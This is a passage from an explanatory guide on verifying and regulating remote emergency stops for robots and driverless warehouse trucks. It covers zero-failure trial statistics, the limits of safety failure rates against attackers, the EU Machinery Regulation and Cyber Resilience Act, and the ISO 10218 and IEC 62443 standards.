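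*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

For 1,000 trials, *p* is about 0.3%. If the stop failed three times in 1,000 on average, a run with no failures, like this one, would still happen about one time in 20.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The number of trials needed depends on the decision. In the earlier example, authenticating stop commands was worthwhile as long as it blocked less than 8% of genuine stops, and 36 trials without a blocked stop are enough to support a rate below that. After ten fleet stops without a failure, a failure rate as high as 26% is still plausible. Few owners can stop a whole fleet hundreds of times, so most of the evidence that a fleet stop works has to come from tests of single trucks and of the service that sends the command.

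The calculation also assumes that each trial is independent and that real use resembles the test. A thousand switches in one afternoon share the same room, battery and temperature, so they provide less information than 100 switches at each of ten places over a week. Combining the results from the five Athena settings would seem to lower the limit to 0.06%, but that figure would apply only to a robot that meets those five settings in equal proportions.

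### Why safety failure rates do not cover attackers

Safety standards also use failure rates. ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety parts of machine controls, defines performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots. A safety function at this level fails dangerously less than once in a million hours on average. For a fleet of 50 trucks that each run 4,000 hours a year, that is an average of less than one dangerous failure in five years.

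Engineers calculate this rate from how often components wear out or break, so it does not cover deliberate attacks. Someone who knows how to disable the stop can do it on all 50 trucks in the same minute, while people are standing in front of them.

Random testing has the same limit. If a programming error lets one particular 32-bit value release the stop, a tester who sends 1,000 random values has about a 1 in 4.3 million chance of finding it. An attacker who reads the firmware can find the value there and send it on the first try.

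A report on an attack test should state what the testers knew, how long they had, which attacks they tried and which ones worked, rather than give a failure rate. A buyer learns much more from "Two specialists with the firmware and a spare truck spent three weeks and could not release the stop over the network" than from 1,000 clean trials, although this result still does not prove that a better attacker would fail.

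### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers new machines, including warehouse trucks and factory arms. Shops can keep selling machines that reached the market under the old rules before that date. The regulation excludes machines built specially for the military or police, most household appliances, and road vehicles that have their own approval rules, such as driverless taxis.

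The requirements are in Annex III. Seven of its sections deal with remote stops, tampering or lost links:

| Section | What the machine must do | What the maker decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.9 | Protect safety-critical software and data from tampering, and collect evidence of changes | The method, such as secure boot |
| 1.2.1 | Withstand foreseeable malicious attempts that could cause danger | Which attempts are foreseeable |
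| 1.2.4.3 | Keep the emergency stop available at all times, and not restart just because someone releases it | How someone releases the stop |
| 1.2.6 | Avoid danger when the network link fails or returns | The safe state |
| 3.2.4 | Let a remote supervisor only stop or start an autonomous machine, or move it to safety | How the supervisor sees the area |
| 3.3 | Respond only to the intended remote controls | The type of authentication |
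| 3.3.3 | Stop a remotely driven machine if no validation signal arrives within a set time | The length of that time |

Section 3.3.3 requires a heartbeat with a timeout for machines that a person drives by remote control. The regulation doesn't specify how long the timeout can be, so a five-second timeout could be legal if the maker can show that it is safe.

Section 3.2.4 comes close to requiring run permission for autonomous machines. A machine that needs remote supervision must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive. The section does not specify whether a brief network dropout makes the function inactive. If it does, a truck would have to stop at every dropout.

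The same section allows the supervisor to act only while they can see the machine's surroundings, directly or through cameras, and while the protective devices work. Taken literally, this rules out a remote stop when the cameras or scanners have failed, which is when a supervisor may need it most. The machine's own emergency stop and automatic stops do not have this restriction. A maker would be wise to let the supervisor's stop work in every condition and explain the choice in the risk assessment.

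Section 1.2.1 has two larger gaps. It covers malicious attempts by "third parties", a term that may not include the owner's employees or the supplier. It also covers only attempts that lead to a hazardous situation, so an attack that leaves 500 trucks safely stopped for a week could fall outside it. Owners who worry about insiders or lost production therefore have to write their own requirements into the purchase contract.

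The maker must compile a technical file with the risk assessment, protective measures and test results, and keep it for at least ten years. Authorities with a good reason can ask for the source code of the safety software. The machine must also be able to record interventions and new safety software versions, and keep this record for five years. The European Union allows this record to be used only to prove to the authorities that the machine complies, so an owner who wants to use it after an attack should make sure the contract grants access to it.

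Most makers can assess their own machines and declare that they comply with EU rules. They must involve an independent body for some products, including safety systems that keep adapting through machine learning. A CE mark, the maker's sign of compliance, therefore doesn't prove that an outsider has tried to attack the robot and failed.

Where applicable, a machine must let its user test the safety functions, and the maker must supply any special equipment the tests require. A buyer can ask for the test procedures before signing a contract and use them in the plan above.

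EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a vision system that detects people could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. A later law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), reduces this overlap. It moves machinery to a part of the AI Act for products that mainly follow the rules of their own sector, according to the guide *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. A note from the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms that the Machinery Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027.

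### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, fills some of these gaps because it applies whether or not a product could endanger people. It covers most products that connect to a device or network, including robot vacuums, and cloud services that the maker provides and the product needs to function. It exempts cars, medical devices and products made only for defence, among other products.

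According to EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the law entered into force on 10 December 2024, applies in part from 11 June and 11 September 2026, and applies in full from 11 December 2027. The rules that took effect in June concern the bodies that assess products. Since September, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours.

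From December 2027, products must come onto the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, according to Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025), which reproduces the legal annex. The annex also requires products to be protected against unauthorised access and against tampering with commands, programs and settings, and to keep their essential functions available after an incident, including an attack that floods them with requests. A mower with the same root password for every customer would clearly fail these requirements.

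The act requires the maker to assess the risks and choose suitable protection, but it has no rule on remote stops or on what a robot must do when its link fails. If the maker decides that the remote stop is an essential function, it must keep the stop available during an attack. Buyers should ask what the maker decided, because the act's general wording allows a maker to decide that the stop is not essential.

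Makers again provide evidence in a technical file with a risk assessment and test reports, and most can assess their own products. The act also requires them to handle vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years, that reflects how long people will use the product. Someone who buys a truck to use for 15 years should check when support ends, a date the maker must state at the time of purchase.

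### ISO 10218 and IEC 62443

International standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but they give makers more detail than the law does. If the European Commission has listed a standard as harmonised under the Machinery Regulation, a machine that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Buyers should check whether the Commission has listed the edition named in the maker's declaration.

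ISO published the current edition of ISO 10218 in 2025. Part 1 is for makers of industrial robots, and part 2 is for companies that install them in a working cell. The standard covers emergency and protective stops in detail and calls for makers and installers to verify that the safety functions work. As ANSI points out, it deals with cybersecurity only as far as an attack could affect safety. It is written mainly for robot arms, and driverless warehouse trucks have their own safety standard, ISO 3691-4.

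IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, with separate parts for owners, installers and makers. Two of its requirements apply directly to remote stops. If an attack prevents normal operation, the system must be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state, which for a truck could mean brakes on and motors off. Security measures must also not block essential functions, such as those that keep people safe. An account that an operator needs for an emergency stop should therefore not lock after several wrong passwords.

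The series defines levels of protection by the type of attacker they should withstand, which avoids the problem with failure rates. Security level 1 covers accidental misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated methods and knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 covers those who also have extensive resources and strong motivation. The owner chooses the level for each part of the site, so the office printer does not need the same protection as the fleet management service.

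Part 4-1 of the series covers how makers develop their products. It requires them to test the security functions and the defences against identified threats, check the product for known flaws, and test whether it resists skilled attackers. It also sets how independent the testers must be from the developers. A certificate for part 4-1 is evidence of a sound process, but it doesn't show that a particular truck's stop resists attack. To check the stop itself, a buyer can ask for the test report on that model, including the software version and the attacks the testers tried.
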